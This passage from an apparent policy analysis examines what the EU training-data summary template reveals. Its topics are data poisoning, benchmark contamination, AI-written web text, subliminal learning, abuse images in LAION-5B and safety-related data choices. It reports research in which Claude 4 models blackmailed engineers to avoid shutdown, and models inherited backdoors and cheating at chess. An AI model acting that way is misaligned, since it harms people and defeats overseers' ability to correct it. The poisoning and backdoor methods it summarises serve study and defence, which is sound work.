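The comparison depends on the same amounts working in a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, which nobody has shown. Still, it shows that a dataset's share of the total is a very poor indicator of the danger. A collection that supplies 0.1% of the text can contain 250 planted documents as easily as one that supplies 30%. A threshold based on share makes some sense for readers who want to know what a model mostly learned from, but much less for those worried about poisoning.

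The list of crawled domains could be slightly more useful for detecting poisoning. In a crawl with website sizes like those in C4, the smallest site in the top 10% has around 15,000 tokens. A single site with 420,000 planted tokens would make a large company's list, but not the list of 1,000 sites that a small company publishes. If the same text were spread over 250 small sites, each would have fewer than 2,000 planted tokens, and they might all be missing from the list. If an attacker added text to a popular website, the site's name on the list would not raise suspicion.

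A lower threshold wouldn't reveal the poison itself either. Even a list of every page would contain only addresses, and the planted pages would look like all the others. Readers can use the named sources to identify exposure to one that is later found to be compromised. Suppose researchers discover in 2027 that a public dataset contains planted text. A hospital that built software on a language model could check the model's summary and, if it names the dataset, ask the company whether it had filtered out the documents and tested for the behaviour. If the summary doesn't name the dataset, the hospital can't rule out exposure, because the company may have used it below the threshold. Exposure is only a reason to investigate, since the company's filters may have removed the text or the behaviour may not have survived post-training.

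### Would attackers learn anything useful?

Since the industry hasn't spelled out its security argument, it has to be reconstructed:

1. Attackers don't know which sources a company trains on.
2. The summary tells them.
3. With that knowledge, they can poison a model more cheaply or more reliably.

The first premise is false for the best-known data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker with little money or skill could poison ten popular datasets. They assumed the attacker knew only the list of web addresses that the datasets' curators publish. For $60, they could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They didn't alter any of this data, but in a local simulation they poisoned 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also showed that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia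 would copy a given article for its downloadable archive, because Wikipedia publishes information about the process.

An attacker in 2023 didn't need a public summary, and an attacker in 2026 hardly needs one either. Anyone can guess that a large language model has trained on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know the mix of data, the model's design or any of the later training. The attackers in the study by Graf and colleagues didn't know which pages anyone would collect.

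The claim that disclosure helps attackers is more plausible for obscure datasets and small websites. If a company disclosed that it had used a little-known collection of programming exercises, an attacker would know where to plant text. But a company can leave small public datasets and privately traded ones unnamed, and the largest websites are easy to guess. The industry's strongest example is the long domain list that a large crawl would require. A list of 1.6 million names would include many small and poorly guarded sites. An attacker could also learn from it that some content from each site had passed the company's filters, which Common Crawl's public index doesn't show. No company had published such a list by August 2026.

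The summary is less useful to an attacker because it describes what a company has already collected, and an attacker has to know what the company will collect next. Companies tend to keep using the same sources, so an old list is still a fair guide, but text planted after a model's training can affect only later versions. People who want to check the current model need to know what data was already collected, which is the information the summary contains.

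The third premise depends on how much easier the attack becomes. In the estimate by Graf and colleagues, filters removed more than nine tenths of the collected documents, so knowing the filters would probably help an attacker more than knowing another website. They point out that developers of open models publish their exact sources and filtering tools, which attackers could use to get past the filters, but they add that nobody has measured how much this would help. This is the best support in the research for the industry's claim, and it concerns filters far more than the names of websites. It counts against the proposal by Warso and colleagues to publish filter scores, but the final template doesn't ask for those.

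### Who could act on a warning

Souly and colleagues judged that publishing their results would help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The same reasoning supports naming sources, provided that someone outside the company can do the inspecting.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six introduced the checks they recommended. They also supplied a fix for the most popular download tool and informed Wikipedia. To look for signs that someone had already used one of the attacks they described, they compared old and new copies of two datasets, and found many changed images but no evidence of an attack. They could do all this because the datasets were public and they knew roughly when each copy had been made.

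However, they didn't need any AI company's summary for it. The summary is useful later, when somebody has to find out which models were trained on a compromised dataset. The dataset's maintainers usually don't know who downloaded it. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned over six months, but they saw only internet addresses, which don't show whether a download was used to train a commercial model. If companies name their datasets, a researcher can warn the businesses that rely on the affected models.

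These benefits, like the harms, are hypothetical. No summary is known to have led anyone to poisoned data, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size when they wrote. But the security argument for naming public datasets is stronger than the argument against it, because attackers can learn about those datasets from their curators, while only the company can tell defenders which ones it used.

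### Dataset versions and file fingerprints

The most useful addition to the form would be the version of each dataset. If researchers found planted text in the March release of a dataset, companies that had used only the January release could tell their customers they were unaffected. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page over time and treating newly added comments as riskier, which also requires dated versions. Since the form already requires a link to each large public dataset, linking to the right release would take a few minutes.

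A version number works less well for datasets that are only lists of web addresses, such as LAION's image collections, because the images at those addresses can change while the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million images, and found that 183 million of them had changed by August 2022. Two companies that download the same version a year apart may train on quite different images.

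A curator can help users detect changes made to files after collection by publishing a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, of each file. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and even a slight change to the file produces a different code. Users recalculate the fingerprints after downloading and discard files that don't match. This also removes files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has resized. Fingerprints don't reveal poison that was already in the data when the curator collected it. If Wikipedia copies an article just before an editor removes a malicious change, the archive keeps the malicious version, and its fingerprint still matches.

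In its summary, a company could give one fingerprint for each named dataset as downloaded, before filtering. Companies have to name so few datasets that this would add little to the form, and competitors would learn almost nothing beyond the names. Researchers who found planted text in one copy of a dataset could then tell immediately whether the company had used the same copy.

Publishing fingerprints of individual crawled pages would be feasible but riskier. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints of 10 billion pages would take up 320 gigabytes. A researcher who discovered a planted page could look up which companies had collected it. But attackers could also look up their own pages, learn which ones companies had collected, and improve their next attempt. The security argument is sound here, because attackers have no other easy way to get that feedback. Companies could instead give the list to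 the AI Office, which has to keep it confidential and could check it whenever researchers report a compromised page.

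## Test questions, AI output and illegal content in training data

Most unwanted content gets into training data without an attacker. Developers who copy large parts of the web also pick up test questions that they later use to grade their models, text that other AI models wrote, and images that are illegal to possess. People call all of these contamination, but each does a different kind of damage, and a different part of the summary is relevant to each.

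### Test questions

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a well-documented case involving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. But the reports, the original fixes and the projects' release notes were already on the public web.

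OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information that appears in the release notes.

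OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the clearest cases for leaks. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

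The benchmark also had faulty tests, which made the contamination matter more. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these had tests that reject correct repairs. A model that fails all 82 can score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model improves its score mainly by knowing details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit, which it can learn from training data. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't establish how many of the 31 GPT-5.2 solved because of its training data, so contamination may have inflated the score by less than that.

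OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

A public summary would have given only weak hints of any of this. The month in which the provider last collected data rules out training on benchmarks whose material appeared later. It doesn't rule out SWE-bench Verified, because the original repairs were public long before OpenAI assembled the tasks. The date also doesn't help if the provider gives it only for "some data", as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. The names of datasets and websites are no more informative. If a summary lists GitHub, which hosts the projects, the model has probably seen some of the repairs, but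 that is true of most models that write code.

A company could even train on the benchmark without naming it in the summary. Assuming 10,000 tokens per task, which is a high estimate, the 500 tasks total 5 million tokens. That is below the 3% threshold for any company that used more than about 170 million tokens of public text.

The template has no question about overlap between training data and test questions, probably because of its purpose. The European Commission requires details where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, and an inflated benchmark score does not infringe anyone's rights. Even the optional box on data processing is for information relevant to those rights. However, according to its notice, the Commission also wants researchers to be able to assess a model's "limitations", which is difficult if nobody outside the company knows whether the model's scores are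 genuine. A list of test data, which rightsholders and NGOs requested in the consultation, would not show whether the same material was also in the training data.

### AI text that companies make and AI text they find

Under the template, companies report AI output differently depending on how they got it. If a company or its contractor generated text for training, the text goes in the section on synthetic data, with the name of the source model. If a crawler copied AI text from a website, it counts as crawled data, and the company doesn't have to estimate how much there is. An AI-written article on a news site, for example, counts as a press article. Two of the template's examples come closest to covering AI text in collected data. One mentions "synthetic data libraries" as a type of website, and the other suggests that the general description of smaller public datasets could indicate whether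 they contain synthetic data.

Companies now pick up a large amount of AI text this way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl releases between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and AI polished, as well as pages that AI wrote entirely. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. Software that detects AI text makes many mistakes, so the researchers corrected the estimates using error rates measured on labelled texts and on pages from before 2022.

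AI text is least common on the websites that the most important other sites link to. In August 2026 it was on 11.6% of pages in that group and 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which contains 90% of all domains. A company's domain list covers the top 10% of domains by amount of content. This is a different ranking, but the two probably overlap a great deal, so the sites that a company may leave off its list are likely to be those with the most AI text.

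### Whether AI text makes models worse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that a language model trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate until its text no longer resembles the original data, which researchers call model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die that matches those rolls, the new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number about 73% of the time. Each further round can lose more numbers and can't bring any back, and a language model can lose rare words and facts in the same way.

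The risk of model collapse depends on what happens to the older data. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports that collapse occurred when researchers threw away the original data and trained largely or entirely on the latest model's output, but not when they added the new text to the old. *Collapse or Thrive* supports this with experiments on three kinds of model. Real developers are closer to the case where the old data is kept, because they can still download Common Crawl releases from before 2022.

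Experiments on larger language models have found some harm, but much less than a collapse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them. Its average score on six benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points in total, depending on the model and on how much real text it got as a starting point. When they trained the same models on a billion tokens from a real training corpus, the smaller model's average rose by 0.7 points and the larger one's didn't change, so the training method itself didn't cause the drop. Filtering the generated texts by how predictable they were to the model produced no gains.

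A billion tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in pre-training. The models in these rounds also trained only on their own text, whereas the web mixes human writing with the output of many models. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) also found that accuracy consistently dropped when the share of synthetic data was high, and that realistic data curation only partly reduced the drop. The AI text that crawlers now collect therefore probably lowers model quality modestly. It could become a serious problem if the share of human text keeps shrinking and companies stop using older data.

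Companies that produce synthetic data on purpose often get better models from it. Nakamura and colleagues think this is because people design the process, for example by writing prompts and checking results, so the improvement comes from outside the model. This is a reason to treat declared and accidental AI text differently. The template does so, but it does not require a measure of either.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

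A model can also take on another model's traits, even when the training data has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Take a language model, the "teacher", and give it a hidden instruction to love owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
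4. Train a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining numbers, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It names owls much more often than before.

Filtering the data by its content doesn't remove the effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model was trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the hidden instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and that a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers picks up a similar shift. The same direction probably means something else inside a different model, which fits the finding that the love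 of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another family.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the training setup. In one case, a student model with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard instruction that had come before every training example.

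Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that much more than a favourite animal can pass between models:

- **A skill.** The teacher had learned to count letters in a text. Its student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.
- **A backdoor.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that had seen only number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names.
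- **Cheating.** The teacher cheated in a computer chess task that nobody could win honestly. Its student, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

All of these students used LoRA, so the results don't contradict the finding that the effect disappears in full training. In the chess experiment, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Those probabilities are available to a company that distils its own model, but not to someone who trains on published AI text.

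The models may not need to share a base model either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models if the training data covers a broad range of subjects. None of these experiments shows how strong the effect is in the training of a leading commercial model, because companies keep their training methods secret.

### What the name of a source model reveals

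The template's rule on synthetic data helps with this problem. If filtering can't catch an inherited trait, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that the next best approach is to find out which model produced the data and test that model. If researchers find that a released model cheats on programming tasks, a business can check whether the summary of the model it uses names the faulty one as a source, and run the same tests. It can also check the summary's field for modified models. If the same name appears there and under synthetic data, the two models share a base, which is when traits pass most reliably.

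But the name doesn't show how the provider used the source model or at which stage of training it used the model's output. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with one extra instruction. A provider could name such a teacher correctly and link to a complete and accurate summary of its training data, and the reader would still learn nothing about the instruction.

The template is weakest where the risk is probably highest, because it doesn't require a company to name its own unreleased models, which are the most likely to share a base model with its next product. A phrase such as OpenAI's "specialized internal" models doesn't identify a model that a business could test.

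### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, from the non-profit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

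The Stanford researchers searched for abuse images without looking at them. They used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compares images' fingerprints with those that child protection organisations keep of known abuse material. They reported the matches to the American and Canadian centres for child protection. Fortune (2023) puts the total at more than 3,200 suspected images. According to LAION, the researchers confirmed 1,008 links that still worked.

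LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version (LAION, 2024) after comparing the images' fingerprints with lists of about 16 million entries from its partner organisations. It removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset, together with tens of millions of others so that nobody could find the illegal images by comparing the old and new versions. LAION had calculated the fingerprints in early 2023 to protect users against the kind of poisoning that Carlini and colleagues had demonstrated.

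LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. The limit covers only images on the lists, since a fingerprint search can't find abuse images that no organisation has recorded yet.

Outsiders could do this work because anyone could download the dataset, and LAION argues that openness is therefore the safest approach. However, the Stanford researchers point out that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central authority holds the data, and copies made before December 2023 may still be in use. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, which delayed its response.

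Searching a closed dataset is up to the company that owns it. Amazon reported that it scanned billions of items from the public web in 2025, flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible abuse material, and removed them all before training. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and concluded that the other 99.6% were false alarms. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child safety officials said Amazon hadn't told them where the material came from. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, an official of the American centre called Amazon's reports "inactionable" for that reason. Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports and supplied the web addresses of the confirmed images.

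The template asks only for a "general description of measures taken", much less than either organisation published. Before the Stanford report, LAION could have honestly answered that it had "rigorous filters" in place, and a reader would have had no reason for concern. LAION now concludes that filters alone aren't reliable enough and recommends lists of known images. Such a list could count as one of the "blacklists" the form suggests, but a company that used only keywords and a classifier would also have answered the question.

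The names of public datasets are more informative here. LAION-5B is so large that any company that used most of it would almost certainly have to name it. The cleaned version has a different name, Re-LAION-5B, so a reader could tell which of the two a company trained on.

### What more detail would change

The easiest improvement for test questions would be for providers to list the benchmarks they searched their data for and the number of matches they removed. Companies already publish their scores on these benchmarks, so the names would reveal nothing new. A provider could also state whether it removes documents with canary strings, which are unique markers that benchmark creators add so that developers can find and delete copies. Neither measure would catch a blog post that discusses a code repair without including the code. Outsiders can question the model, as OpenAI did, but a model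 that shows no sign of knowing the answers may still have seen them. An evaluator would have to search the training data to find out. OpenAI prefers to avoid the problem by using tests that experts write in private.

Dates would help most with estimating how much AI text came from the web. If a provider stated how much of its text came from each year's crawls, readers could apply the estimates by Visokay and colleagues. If half of a model's pages came from crawls before 2022 and half from August 2026, about an eighth of the pages would contain AI text before any filtering.

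For synthetic data, a provider could give a size band, as it does for each modality, and state whether the source model shares a base with the new one. Access to the data would help less here than in the other cases, because an inspector who read all the data in the owl experiment would find only numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the changes such data would make to a model's weights correlate with the direction of the teacher's trait. An auditor might use this to detect a hidden trait, but would need the data, the model's weights and a trait to look for. Access to the source model would probably be more useful than access to the data.

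For illegal images, a provider could name the organisations whose lists it used, the date of the lists and the number of confirmed matches. The count should include only confirmed matches, because Amazon's first count was about 250 times too high. Checking this information requires access to the images or their fingerprints, and LAION's partners could help with the fingerprints alone. A company could send the fingerprints of its images to a child protection organisation, which would compare them with its own list and report the matches. The organisation would learn almost nothing else about the data, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse this check.

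## Data choices that affect a model's safety

Poisoned pages, stray test questions and illegal images end up in training data against the developer's wishes. Developers also affect a model's safety by deciding which dangerous knowledge to leave out, what text about AI to include, which principles to teach and which behaviour to reward. Researchers have tested all four, and the European Commission's template reveals very little about any of them.

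### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons. But the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can make it accessible again with a little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model resists such training better if it never learned the material.

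The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the data for some of the models, a program searched every document for keywords taken from a collection of texts on risky biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of the data and put back the ones it judged harmless.

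The filtered models did much worse on tests of weapons-related biology but no worse on tests of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the effect of filtering lasted through this training.

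Filtering training data helps much less when the prompt contains the information. The filtered models answered well too when the question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer, so a chatbot that can search the web could recover much of what the filter removed. No tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it text containing the answer. The tests also measured knowledge of facts related to biological weapons, not the ability to build one.

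Filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filter removes single tokens instead of whole documents, so a news article can lose two sentences about drug doses and keep the rest. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones.

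Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The unfiltered model also did poorly, so it is hard to predict how filtering would affect a much stronger one.

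Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of recognising harmful texts. A large model given a written description of what to flag did best on AI-written test documents, but adding it as a second check made the filter worse on real data. Readers can therefore learn little about whether a company's filter works from a statement that it uses a classifier.

A scientific paper on how a virus adapts to a new host is lawful, so the template's question about illegal content doesn't cover it. A company can keep or filter out such papers without saying so in the summary. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that had voluntarily mentioned in public that they filter harmful content, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

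### What a model reads about AI

Most language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts make a model behave worse. They wrote 4,174 questions with the help of an AI model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values.

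The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For two of them, AI models wrote millions of documents about AI systems in situations like those in the article-based questions. The AI models wrote no documents for the textbook-based questions, so the last column below shows whether the effect carries over to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
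|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank in post-training but did not disappear. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suspect that post-training corrects a behaviour more easily if the earlier training data contained a lot of it. So even if a summary disclosed that a company had trained on many such stories, readers couldn't conclude that the model was less safe.

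Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a commercial model would misbehave. Still, adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points.

In this experiment, adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, but the template's questions about data processing cover only removal. The added documents would count as synthetic data, so a company that copied the experiment wouldn't have to disclose their subject or number.

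### Training towards written principles

Anthropic does something similar with a statement of its own principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training and its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic turns principles into training data. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4:

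- **Examples of good behaviour.** About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, in which the AI always resisted the temptation, lowered the average rate of misconduct in three tests only from 22% to 15%.
- **Examples with reasons.** When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.
- **Advice to others.** In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasons.
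- **Documents and stories.** In a separate experiment, AI-written documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also explain why a good result on a safety test can mislead. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The public summary doesn't have to disclose this kind of training.

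Other researchers have found that principles learned this way can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of fair rules. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one of the two principles, and then on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

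When the two principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on text about the charter. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation, since both showed knowledge of the charter and claimed to care about it.

The two studies are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through later training that was consistent with the documents. Baines and colleagues agree that the documents help when the rest of the training is consistent with them. Both results suggest that a reader would need to know about fairly small parts of the data. The 164 examples would not be visible in the template's size bands.

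### Tasks and scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, the rule for scoring the model's attempts matters as much as the task. For example, a model trained to repair programs may learn to delete the tests of its repairs if that lets it pass.

Small changes to training tasks can affect safety too. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its tasks for teaching harmless behaviour were plain conversations, although people were starting to use the models as agents that operate software. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to those tasks and varied the instructions. The model didn't need the tools to answer, but after training on the modified tasks, it misbehaved much less as an agent.

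Baines and colleagues found that the training method also matters. In one test, a model that had read the charter followed it 34% more than a comparison model after learning from examples, but only 8% more after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The tasks were equally ambiguous in both cases.

No field on the template covers these tasks as such. Depending on who or what made them and scored the attempts, they belong in different places:

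1. If an AI model writes the tasks or judges the attempts, the provider reports this as synthetic data.
2. If people write the tasks or rate the answers, the provider describes this under "other sources".
3. If a program scores the attempts, as is common in coding and mathematics, the form has no place for the program.
4. The model's own attempts probably don't count at all, because the section on synthetic data covers the outputs of "another AI model".

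Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions reinforcement learning only in its descriptions of text and images, which include "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". It doesn't give the number or kinds of tasks or describe how Anthropic scored them. The form doesn't require these details.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer trained one version of its model for ability and another for safety, then trained the final model on the outputs of both. On the summary form, the safety version would count as a source of synthetic data. Because it was not released, the developer would only have to describe it in general terms, although it supplied much of the final model's safety training.

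### What regulators can learn

Regulators can demand more than the public summary contains. The technical documentation under Annex XI covers data cleaning and filtering, the design of the training process, and "what the model is designed to optimise for", which should include the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning.

The voluntary Code of Practice comes with a model documentation form, on which companies record how they selected their data and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, gives filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. Companies that sign the chapter report their measures to the AI Office. Companies do not have to publish any of these documents in full.

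The public learns about these choices mainly from system cards, the reports on safety tests that some companies publish with a new model. The template doesn't apply to system cards, so a company can decide what to say in them about data.

### One model, two descriptions

Anthropic published the summary for Claude Opus 5 on 23 July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model is dated one day later. The table compares the summary with the card's description of how Anthropic trained the model.

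| Subject | Public summary | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over 10 trillion tokens and over 1 billion images | No figure |
| Sources | Public, licensed and other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data, printed texts | Public web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data |
| Dates | Some data collected up to July 2026 | Knowledge up to May 2026 |
| Filtering | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content | Several methods, including removal of duplicates and classification |
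| Human raters | Preference data, without saying who produced it | Paid workers who choose between answers and test safety |
| Principles | Not mentioned | Post-training towards the values in the constitution |
| Cybersecurity | Not mentioned | No deliberate training on such tasks |

The summary describes the data's sources better than the card does, but the card better explains what the training was for. The summary shows that Anthropic trained on licensed works, printed texts, and the conversations of users who allowed it.

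The summary and the card also seem inconsistent about data labelled by paid workers. According to the card, Anthropic hires such workers to improve its models. The data they label belongs under "other sources" in the summary, but that field lists only "acquired physical texts". Unless these workers contributed only to other models, the field is incomplete. The AI Office could settle this by asking Anthropic.

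The most important data choice in the card concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with 250 attempts per model. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of them, compared with 22 for the older Opus 4.8 and 221 for the stronger Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about six times as well as Opus 4.8 even though Anthropic left one kind of task out of its training. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model's greater general ability. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

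Companies have reasons to make such statements. The developer Willison, quoting Anthropic's announcement that it "intentionally avoided" cyber training, hopes this will keep the US government from shutting the model down. But outsiders can't check the statement, and the company doesn't have to repeat it in the public summary, where a false answer could lead to a fine.

AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) grades the summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, similar to the grades for Anthropic's other models. But it gives the data processing section 90% for transparency, even though that section describes the removal of illegal content in one sentence and doesn't mention dangerous knowledge. The score measures how well Anthropic filled in the form, so gaps in the form itself don't lower it.

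### Should the public summary cover these choices?

Companies have a good legal argument against adding such questions. Article 53 concerns the content used for training, and text that a filter removed was not used. The template is also built around legal rights, and few people have a right that depends on whether a model was trained on text about viruses.

The European Commission's notice weakens this argument. It lists scientific research among the interests that the summary serves, based on the freedom of science in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and says researchers should be able to evaluate the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The Commission already asks about the removal of illegal content. Recital 107 still rules out much technical detail, but a question about the kinds of lawful content a company removed wouldn't be technical.

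Misuse is a better reason for caution, because a full list of keywords or deleted documents would show someone who wants to build a weapon what to read. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, but people have to register to download the collection that supplied the keywords. A company would give an attacker almost no help by naming a category, such as "biological weapons", or by stating the share of documents it removed.

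The benefit to researchers is limited. Chen and colleagues could measure their filter's effect only because they had trained a second model without it. An outsider who tests a single commercial model can't tell whether a filter lowered its score, and the model may refuse to answer anyway. To show a filter's effect, companies would have to publish their own comparison or let an evaluator make one.

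Disclosure would help more with research on training methods. Baines and colleagues say their experiments may not reflect what leading companies do, and that more transparency would help settle whether their results apply. A company could disclose roughly how much of its data consists of documents about AI behaviour without publishing any of them.

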